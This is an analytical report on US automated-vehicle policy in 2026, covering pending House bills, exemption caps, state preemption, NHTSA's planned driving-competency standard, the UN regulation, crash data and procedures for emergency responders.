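Three bills in the House of Representatives would affect automated vehicles most. They got much further in committee than on the floor.

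| Bill | Cap on exempt vehicles | Safety case | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) | No change | Required for every ADS | Subcommittee approval, 12–11, on 10 February |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389) | 90,000 in the February text; no section on exemptions in the May text | Not required | Committee approval, 48–1, in May |
| BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) | No change in its provisions on automation | Required for automated trucks and buses | Committee approval, 62–2, on 22 May |

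The SELF DRIVE Act as introduced did not include the higher cap. It is easy to attribute the cap to the wrong bill because the first two bills came before the same subcommittee on the same day.

### The proposal for 90,000 exempt vehicles

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), in the version the subcommittee approved, would have raised the limit for a commercial exemption from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles in any 12 months and allowed an exemption to last up to five years. One company could then have built as many as 450,000 exempt vehicles in five years, compared with the 5,000 that Zoox may build in two.

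In 2017 the House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act that would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on it.

The February text also gave NHTSA a year to decide on a complete application. After that, the application would count as approved unless the agency had explained in writing what was missing. NHTSA took 342 days to decide on Zoox's application, so it would have met the deadline by about three weeks. General Motors applied for an exemption for its Origin robotaxi in February 2022. If that application was complete, the company would have had its exemption under such a rule by February 2023, eight months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

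The bill also failed to specify what terms would apply to an exemption approved by default when NHTSA missed the deadline. NHTSA now sets the terms of each exemption, and those for Zoox require crash reports and allow the agency to stop the fleet. Under the bill, a company might have received permission for 90,000 vehicles a year with none of the conditions that make a large exemption tolerable. Congress could have avoided this by writing minimum conditions into the law.

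There is still a reasonable argument for a higher cap. The current cap applies only to vehicles that do not meet a standard, so it does little to limit the number of automated cars on the road and does not restrict Waymo at all. But an exempt design may have undiscovered faults, and a low cap limits how many people are exposed to them. A cap that rose as a company reported safe operation would address both concerns better than an immediate increase to 90,000.

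The full committee approved the bill in May, apparently without the increase. The table of contents in its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated 19 May, has no section on general exemptions. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) confirm in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, a client note from Holland & Knight, that the approved bill contained no major provisions on automated vehicles. The vote was 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. The committee presumably left out the disputed parts to win such a large majority.

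### Manual controls in the SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* in the House on 5 February. The bill would make by statute many of the changes that NHTSA is trying to make one standard at a time. It would bar safety standards from requiring "manually operated controls and equipment intended only to support a human driver" in a vehicle that only an ADS drives.

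In return, a vehicle that carries people would need to give an occupant a way to command the ADS to stop the vehicle safely, and then let the occupant get out. NHTSA left this matter open in its brake proposal, which AAMVA criticised. The bill would require this function without prescribing a particular button, which seems about right, although passengers might still have to look for the control.

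The clause clearly covers steering wheels and brake pedals. Mirrors are less certain because of the word "only", since passengers also check them before opening a door. The bill defines the vehicles it covers by how they drive in "any routine or normal operating condition", so controls that technicians attach for repairs would probably not disqualify Tesla's Cybercab.

Two other provisions would help different companies:

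- NHTSA could allow limited paid service as part of testing, with limits on vehicles, mileage or revenue. Newer companies such as Zoox could also use the testing allowance that now favours established carmakers like Tesla.
- A manufacturer could disable the driver's controls temporarily while the ADS is driving. Waymo could keep its pedals and still prevent a passenger from using them.

The SELF DRIVE Act leaves the disputed cap at 2,500 vehicles, but the first provision would open a second route to paid service with no fixed limit. NHTSA would have to make sure that testing did not become "de facto deployment" of vehicles that do not meet the standards.

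### The safety case

The bill would bar a manufacturer from selling an automated vehicle, or putting it into commerce, without a safety case that supports the manufacturer's conclusion that the ADS will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The safety case would describe the sensors, brakes and backup systems, the conditions in which the ADS can drive, and the criteria the company used to judge its performance. The company would also explain how the system detects pedestrians and emergency vehicles, obeys local traffic law and reaches a safe stop.

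By 30 September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring safety cases. It could demand to see a manufacturer's safety case but would not have to approve it before sales began. Each manufacturer would choose its own acceptance criteria, so two companies could comply while aiming for quite different levels of safety. The requirement would go further than current federal law but would be much less demanding than a driving test.

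The text also needs two corrections. It requires manufacturers to address the competencies in paragraph (5), but the list is in paragraph (4), and paragraph (5) is about a report to Congress. The deadline for a federal rule on crash data, 30 September 2026, has already passed.

### What states would lose

Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a state could not prohibit a manufacturer "in whole or in part" from selling an automated vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce if the manufacturer had a safety case. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) called similar wording in the January draft "crucial". States would keep their authority over traffic laws, registration, inspections, insurance, congestion and other subjects.

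That list does not mention permits for driverless operation. California could argue that its DMV permits concern the use of a vehicle on the road, which the bill does not forbid states to regulate. A robotaxi company could reply that keeping its cars off the road until an official approves them partly prohibits their introduction into commerce. This argument is plausible, especially since the bill lists so many other state powers. The Public Utilities Commission's permits look more likely to survive because they apply to passenger carriers, though Zoox and Tesla are manufacturers as well as carriers. If Congress wants to keep or abolish state permits, it should name them in the bill.

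States could no longer require manufacturers to report the more serious crashes. Manufacturers would report them to a federal database instead. State agencies could see the data but would have to follow federal rules on confidential business information.

### The dispute over wider preemption

Latta argued for national safety standards in place of varying state rules (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). An association representing Waymo and other companies supported the bill, while unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis, argued that automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error.

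Differing state rules burden companies, but mainly in how they operate. Section 30103 already prevents a state from demanding its own brake design where a federal standard applies, and California, Texas, Nevada and Florida do not seem to want one. The gain for companies from the wider clause would be freedom from some operating restrictions. Bilirakis's argument supports letting safe systems onto the road, but it doesn't show that a particular system is safe, which a state permit is meant to check.

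The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the January draft. In testimony to the subcommittee, Brooks (2026) warned that companies could start commercial service without telling the public and without "even minimal safety evaluation" by the federal government. He also complained that companies would report less about crashes than NHTSA already requires. The bill that Latta introduced three weeks later still had no approval step, but it required companies to report every quarter how many miles their systems had driven, which would let NHTSA calculate crash rates. Mileage reports are useful, but they don't replace reports on minor crashes, which can reveal a fault before it kills someone.

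Traffic jams on 4 July and failures during a power cut drew public scrutiny of robotaxis in San Francisco, and the city took its concerns to Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). On 28 July Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of the city, introduced a bill for standard procedures when automated vehicles meet emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). National procedures could help fire crews across the country, and Congress could set them without taking control of permits away from the states.

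California's November ban on Waymo's highway driving supports both sides to some extent. The state responded to a danger on its own roads without waiting for a federal recall, but Waymo then stopped driving on highways nationwide, so one state's decision affected passengers in other states. The SELF DRIVE Act would preserve state traffic laws, and a highway ban might count as one. But a state that could only write traffic rules could no longer withhold permission until a company had fixed the problem.

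Leaving permits with the states is the better course at least until NHTSA has its own performance standard. If they were removed before then, nobody would have a duty to examine an automated system before it carries the public.

### Prospects in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act passed its subcommittee by one vote. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the vote took place in the full Energy and Commerce Committee, but the committee's memorandum for the *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) shows that it was a subcommittee session. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had sponsored the bill with Latta, withdrew her support and voted no. She said she still believed Congress would agree on a bipartisan law. Peters and colleagues wrote that the committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement by June, though its leaders hoped to add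 the bill to a larger transport package. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly drafting its own bill.

The BUILD America 250 Act was to be the core of that package. Its section on trucks and buses would direct the Department of Transportation to develop a safety standard within two years. Manufacturers would have to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, a clearer test than the SELF DRIVE Act's "unreasonable risk". A human would still have to be on board when a vehicle carried placarded hazardous materials or mainly children. The office of Rep. Fong, who promoted the truck provisions, reported wide industry support.

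These provisions mostly concern how companies operate trucks. They would not remove the foot brake from the standards for heavy vehicles, because another committee is responsible for vehicle design. According to the text of the Holland & Knight note, only a committee had passed the framework, not the full House as stated in the note's headline.

The full House never voted on the package. After the November elections, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that a vote was unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. Obando (2026) reported in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* that a temporary extension keeps existing transport programmes running until 11 December. Congress could extend them again without addressing automated vehicles.

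Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their supporters would have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority. Rick Larsen, who is due to lead the transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD text, so the truck provisions may return early. The SELF DRIVE Act falls under the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Latta would first need to win back Democrats such as Dingell.

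## Federal tests of how well an automated system drives

By early December 2026, NHTSA had not proposed a federal test of how well an automated driving system drives. It had begun work on one and was relying on crash reports and recalls in the meantime.

### A stopped school bus

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a stopped school bus at 50 km/h. The bus is 12 m long, its red lights are flashing, and a child is about to cross the road just in front of the bus. If the robotaxi's brakes only just meet Standard No. 135, it needs 20 m to stop. If the ADS recognizes the signals and sends the braking command 30 m before the bus, the car stops 10 m behind it. If the command comes only 5 m before the bus, the car passes the bus and reaches the child's path at about 22 km/h. If the ADS classifies the bus as parked, the car drives past without slowing down.

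The robotaxi meets the brake standard because its brakes are equally good each time. In a brake test, the testers decide when the car should stop, which the automated driving system (ADS) has to do on the road.

Waymo's cars have made mistakes of this kind. They repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026), a Bloomberg story from July. Waymo had also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

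NHTSA acknowledged the gap in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), which said that the agency's regulatory notices had "focused more on the design of the vehicles" than on the performance of the ADS.

### AV STEP, the voluntary programme

NHTSA's first detailed plan for overseeing how automated systems drive was the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP, which it proposed on 15 January, in the last week of the Biden administration. The national programme would have been voluntary. Companies that joined would have had to report on their operations, let NHTSA publish some of the information, and have independent assessors examine their safety work. In return, they could have obtained exemptions from safety standards. The programme did not include a driving test, but NHTSA would have learned how participating companies managed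 safety without waiting for an accident.

NHTSA withdrew the plan on 26 June 2026, the day it published the brake proposal. Crowell & Moring date the original proposal to January 2026, but NHTSA gives the year as 2025 in its notice of withdrawal.

NHTSA withdrew AV STEP mainly because the comments suggested that participation would be "minimal", and the agency had wanted to oversee a large share of automated driving through the programme. According to Crowell & Moring, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that for most companies the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits of membership. The ACES Mobility Coalition also objected to new operating restrictions. Commenters disagreed about how the programme would fit with state rules, and some had doubts about the independent assessors.

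The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, drew the opposite conclusion from the programme's voluntary design and asked NHTSA to make it mandatory. That would have solved the problem of participation but probably also caused a long dispute over the agency's powers, since federal law does not require companies to get approval before selling a car. NHTSA said it was pursuing the same goals in other ways, such as demonstration exemptions for American vehicles, a faster procedure for commercial exemptions, and simpler crash reporting. None of these is a substitute for examining how a company that needs no exemption makes sure its cars drive safely.

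Less than a month later, the Department of Transportation asked Congress for another voluntary programme. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) quotes a letter of 22 July in which Secretary Sean Duffy called for a pilot "with preemptive authority", meaning it would override state laws. Relief from state permits might attract the companies that saw too little benefit in AV STEP. Duffy also asked for national data sharing and mandatory safety management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to find and correct risks.

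### The planned performance standard

In a speech on 10 March 2026, *National AV Safety Forum*, Morrison announced that NHTSA was working towards minimum standards for "ADS competency". He said no government had yet written driving requirements objective enough to serve as a US safety standard. NHTSA would first have to decide which aspects of driving to measure, how to measure them, and what level of performance is safe enough.

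The federal regulatory agenda lists the project as RIN 2127-AM99. In the 7 July edition, it was at the pre-rule stage, when an agency gathers information before deciding what to propose. According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), NHTSA plans to ask the public how to assess an ADS and then to identify "behavioral competencies", or things the system must be able to do. Each would have its own test and measures for predicting and tracking safety. NHTSA lists this work separately from its eight rulemakings to adapt existing standards, including those on mirrors and stability control.

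Stopping for a school bus could be one such competency. A usable test would have to specify the bus, its lights, the car's approach speed, the weather and where the car must stop. Morrison told Bloomberg that a manufacturer must be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. But if NHTSA publishes one exact scenario, a company can tune its software to it, and the car may still fail on an ordinary street, where the bus may be around a bend or half hidden by a lorry. If testers improvise, the manufacturer can't know the result in advance. NHTSA could publish a range of speeds, distances and light conditions and require the car to pass anywhere within it. Its automatic emergency braking standard already uses speed ranges this way.

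In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described studies of better tools for such tests. One is augmented reality, in which a real car on a track responds to a mixture of physical and virtual objects, so the child in the bus scenario could be virtual. The agency is also studying simulation, as well as independent trip recorders that could show what was around a car, so that investigators need not depend on the car's own sensors.

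The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has a related project with NHTSA. NIST plans to run different companies' systems in the same simulation and judge whether they made "the best available choice". Judging choices is more informative than counting collisions, because a car can pass a school bus illegally without hitting anyone. It is also harder to turn into a legal requirement, because competent drivers often disagree about the best choice.

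On 30 July NHTSA announced a partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to speed up the work. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, Morrison called the consortium ASCEND, short for Advancing America's Safety and Competitiveness for the Evolution of National Deployments (NHTSA's announcement spells it "A2SCEND"). It will first work on ADS competency. Later it may look for repeatable ways to measure good driving in normal conditions, and for warning signs, such as near misses, that predict crashes. NHTSA has also invited companies to help develop tests at its vehicle research centre in Ohio.

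The consortium has $5 million for three years, about the price of 40 Waymo Ojais by Morgan Stanley's estimate. That is little money for such a hard problem, so much will depend on what the companies contribute. They have the best data on how automated cars behave, but they also have an interest in pass marks that their current systems already meet. NHTSA could reduce the risk of this interest influencing the standard by publishing the evidence for each pass mark when it proposes the standard.

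Morrison wants the competency standards from the consortium within a year, by about July 2027, and aims to adopt a final rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA would then have about 18 months to draft a proposal, consider the comments and finish the rule. Its rule on occupant protection took about two years, even though it already had established crash tests for that. Sidley considers it "not at all clear" that the agency will finish in time.

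A final standard would also affect the states. If NHTSA adopted a weak driving test, companies could argue that section 30103 overrides stricter state requirements on the same subject. Sidley quotes the agency as hoping for "a single national standard" to replace differing state rules.

### The UN regulation of June 2026

The United Nations has a forum in Geneva where governments agree on common vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems and a parallel UN regulation for countries that use a different treaty. According to NHTSA, the United States voted in favour, along with China, Japan and Europe. The drafting took about ten years.

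The global regulation does not set a driving test with a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes its approach as a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the manufacturer's main duties:

- run a safety management system
- test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads
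- document a safety case showing that the ADS can do the whole task of driving
- monitor the vehicles after sale and report on their safety

The draft's benchmark was a "competent and careful human driver". This is easy to apply to the school bus, because such a driver stops, but it is less clear how much the driver would slow down beside a row of parked cars from which a child might run out. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a hypothetical human driver is a sensible starting point but not enough without objective criteria. Otherwise manufacturers would not know how to certify compliance, and NHTSA would not know how to check it.

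A European approval authority can reject a weak safety case, but under self-certification two American manufacturers could each certify that they had met the benchmark while interpreting it quite differently. This is why Morrison, five weeks after the vote, called the text "not nearly robust enough for US regulations". He regards it as a starting point for further talks. NHTSA was more favourable in its notice of 31 July, calling the regulation a "standardized global roadmap" for manufacturers. The two statements are compatible because a company can use the framework to organise its safety work in every country even if no American regulation requires it.

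The vote creates a limited obligation for the United States, which belongs to the UN's 1998 agreement on global technical regulations. A country that votes for a regulation under that agreement must promptly submit it to its own rulemaking process and try to reach a decision quickly, but it does not have to adopt the text. If it has not decided within a year, it must report on its progress then and every year after that. NHTSA will therefore have to submit its first report in the summer of 2027 unless it has decided by then. The planned performance standard would be the natural place to consider the UN text.

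UN News' headline *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) could mislead American readers, because the regulation did not change any US standard. A car without a brake pedal still needed the same certification or exemption after the vote.

### Crash reports and recalls

In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes involving an ADS or a level 2 driver assistance system, the level just below an ADS. Before the order, the agency learned of such crashes by chance, from news stories, the police or companies that volunteered the information. NHTSA reduced the requirements in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report certain crashes that rarely led to further enquiries, several companies no longer have to report the same crash, and a company with no crashes in a month no longer has to report that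 it had none. The agency is preparing a proposed rule to add the reporting duty to its regulations.

From then until the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving level 2 systems. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Because the order covers both kinds of system, some of the investigations and recalls may concern driver assistance rather than driverless cars.

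NHTSA's power over safety defects also covers an ADS. Its investigators normally start with a preliminary evaluation, collecting complaints, crash reports and the company's data. If they still suspect a defect, they begin a more detailed engineering analysis. The agency can then request a recall and finally order one.

This system has corrected faults, but usually after they have appeared on public roads. Some faults may not appear in crash reports. If a robotaxi drives past a school bus and hits nobody, there is no crash to report, so NHTSA needs another source, such as the bus cameras that the Austin school district used to record Waymo's cars in 2025.

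Recalls also deal with one manufacturer at a time, and the others do not learn from them what standard they must meet. Morrison conceded this in his July speech, saying it is not fair "to play whack-a-mole" while the agency stays silent about what it expects. NHTSA is therefore writing new guidance to replace its voluntary document of 2017. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* sets out a plan to publish drafts chapter by chapter and take comments for a year. The subjects include emergency crews, remote assistance and what a vehicle should do after a crash. Companies will not have to follow the guidance, but Sidley expects it could influence investigations and enforcement.

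### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

The figure of 517 crashes leaves out how far the automated cars drove, so it does not show whether they are safer than human drivers. If one company reports 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 10 in 1 million, the first has ten times as many crashes but only a fifth of the crash rate. The total also combines minor collisions with serious ones, and crashes the ADS caused with crashes in which someone hit a waiting robotaxi. It is not directly comparable with the numbers for human drivers, which mostly come from police reports. People often settle a scraped bumper without calling the police, while a robotaxi's sensors record it. NHTSA also changed the reporting rules in June 2025, so a lower count after that date would not by itself mean the cars had improved.

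A fair comparison with human drivers needs the miles driven and a group of human drivers on similar roads. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that the results of such comparisons vary. One of the largest peer-reviewed comparisons is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), published in Traffic Injury Prevention. It covers Waymo's driving with no human at the wheel through January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

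The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports to NHTSA and its mileage from the company. For human drivers, they used crash data from the same areas, limited to similar vehicles and to the types of road on which Waymo drove, and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. They compared the rates for 11 types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. Waymo did not do significantly worse than the human drivers in any of the 11 types.

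These are large differences, and chance is an unlikely explanation for them. The study still has important limits:

- Its researchers worked for Waymo. NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so outsiders can check those, but they have to rely on the company for the mileage.
- It leaves out freeways, where Waymo later had trouble with construction zones.
- It does not cover the Ojai, or the cities that Waymo entered after January 2025.
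- It measures crashes only, so blocking an ambulance or passing a school bus has no effect on the result.

The Waymo study also covered too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths. Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That is almost five times the distance in the study.

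The result is good evidence that one company's system avoided most injury crashes on city streets. It does not show how safe Tesla's or Zoox's systems are, because they use different sensors and software. NHTSA could make such comparisons possible for every company by requiring each to report its mileage along with its crashes.

### Whether the driving test should come first

Safety groups and unions argue that NHTSA should not let companies remove the controls until the agency has a test of how well the ADS drives. The National Safety Council went further in its comment on AV STEP, writing that "unproven" technology should not operate on public roads where conditions are unpredictable. Consumer Reports, commenting on the UN draft rather than on brake pedals, wants regulators to treat an ADS as a driver and hold it to enforceable standards.

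NHTSA replies that the two matters are separate. Morrison said in his March speech that a vehicle nobody will ever drive "doesn't get safer because it has a foot pedal". In July he compared dropping the pedal but keeping the braking requirements to using a scalpel instead of a hatchet.

NHTSA is right about the pedal itself, because a passenger in the back of a Waymo can't reach it and so couldn't use it to help the child at the school bus. Waiting for the test could also delay Tesla's and Zoox's vehicles until 2029 or later, while Waymo kept expanding without being tested.

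The critics' argument about oversight is stronger. Manufacturers that no longer need exemptions will no longer be subject to conditions such as Zoox's monthly reports, and they will have less reason to help finish a demanding performance standard. NHTSA could prevent this without holding back the brake rule if, before the rule takes effect, it issued another general order like the one on crashes, requiring every company with driverless cars to report mileage, traffic violations and interference with emergency services.

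Congress could also set the order of the reforms itself. The Congressional Research Service lists, as one option for legislation, directing NHTSA on how to evaluate automated vehicles.

### How emergency crews stop or move a vehicle

If an ordinary car is in their way, firefighters can ask the driver to move it or, if the driver has gone, get in and steer while others push. With a driverless car, they depend first on the ADS to notice the sirens, lights or cones and keep clear. In his letter to developers of 8 July, Morrison called the failure to do so a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that falls short even though no part has broken (NHTSA, 2026). He also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

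If the car doesn't keep clear, the crew has to contact the company, usually through a telephone number on the vehicle or an intercom inside. The remote staff's ability to help varies, as Morrison described in March. Some can only watch, talk to people at the scene, or answer yes-or-no questions from the ADS. Others can "nudge" the car in one direction or mark a trail of points for it to follow, which may be enough to clear a lane. A few companies may have a full set of remote driving controls, so an employee can drive the car away.

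All of these methods need a data connection, and all but remote driving need a working ADS. If either fails, a crew can drive a Waymo once the company has released the controls. With a Cybercab or a Zoox robotaxi, the crew may have to lift the wheels onto dollies or wait for the company's field staff. Crews therefore need to know in advance how to release the parking brake and how to make sure the car will not start moving while they work around it.

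Morrison does not want the solution to depend on the crews. "They're not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off," he told Bloomberg in July. This also weakens the case for keeping a steering wheel so that crews can move a robotaxi, since moving it would take a firefighter away from the fire.

The July letter did not require any particular response time or procedure. Fischer points out that it names no company and sets no performance standard, though in it NHTSA warns that it will use its enforcement powers. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests that the details point to Waymo. NHTSA asked developers to present their solutions at meetings, which it would schedule by the end of the month. On 30 July Morrison reported "very positive responses", including a recall, and said he was starting meetings with several companies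 that morning.

Representative Mullin's bill would turn these expectations into legal duties. According to Fischer, its main provisions are:

- Companies would give every emergency agency in their area a response guide and a rescue sheet in an international format, and update them within five days of an important change.
- They would run a hotline at all hours and answer it within 30 seconds.
- A federal procedure would let officials close an area to automated vehicles for up to 72 hours, and the vehicles would have to comply within two minutes.
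- NHTSA would have two years to issue minimum performance standards for how the vehicles support emergency crews.

The Department of Transportation could impose civil penalties on companies that did not comply. The deadlines are ambitious but sensible. An ambulance at 50 km/h covers more than 400 m in the 30 seconds allowed for answering the hotline, and the car still has to move after that. The area closures may therefore help more than the hotline, because they keep robotaxis away from a fire in the first place. They would help less in the first minutes, when the crew may not have reported the exact location.

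NHTSA could adopt some of these requirements itself. Its planned competency tests could include an emergency scene with flares, hoses and an officer directing traffic by hand. It could also recommend in its guidance that all companies use the same telephone procedure and external brake release. Common procedures matter more for emergency crews than for passengers, because a fire department may deal with cars from three companies in one night.
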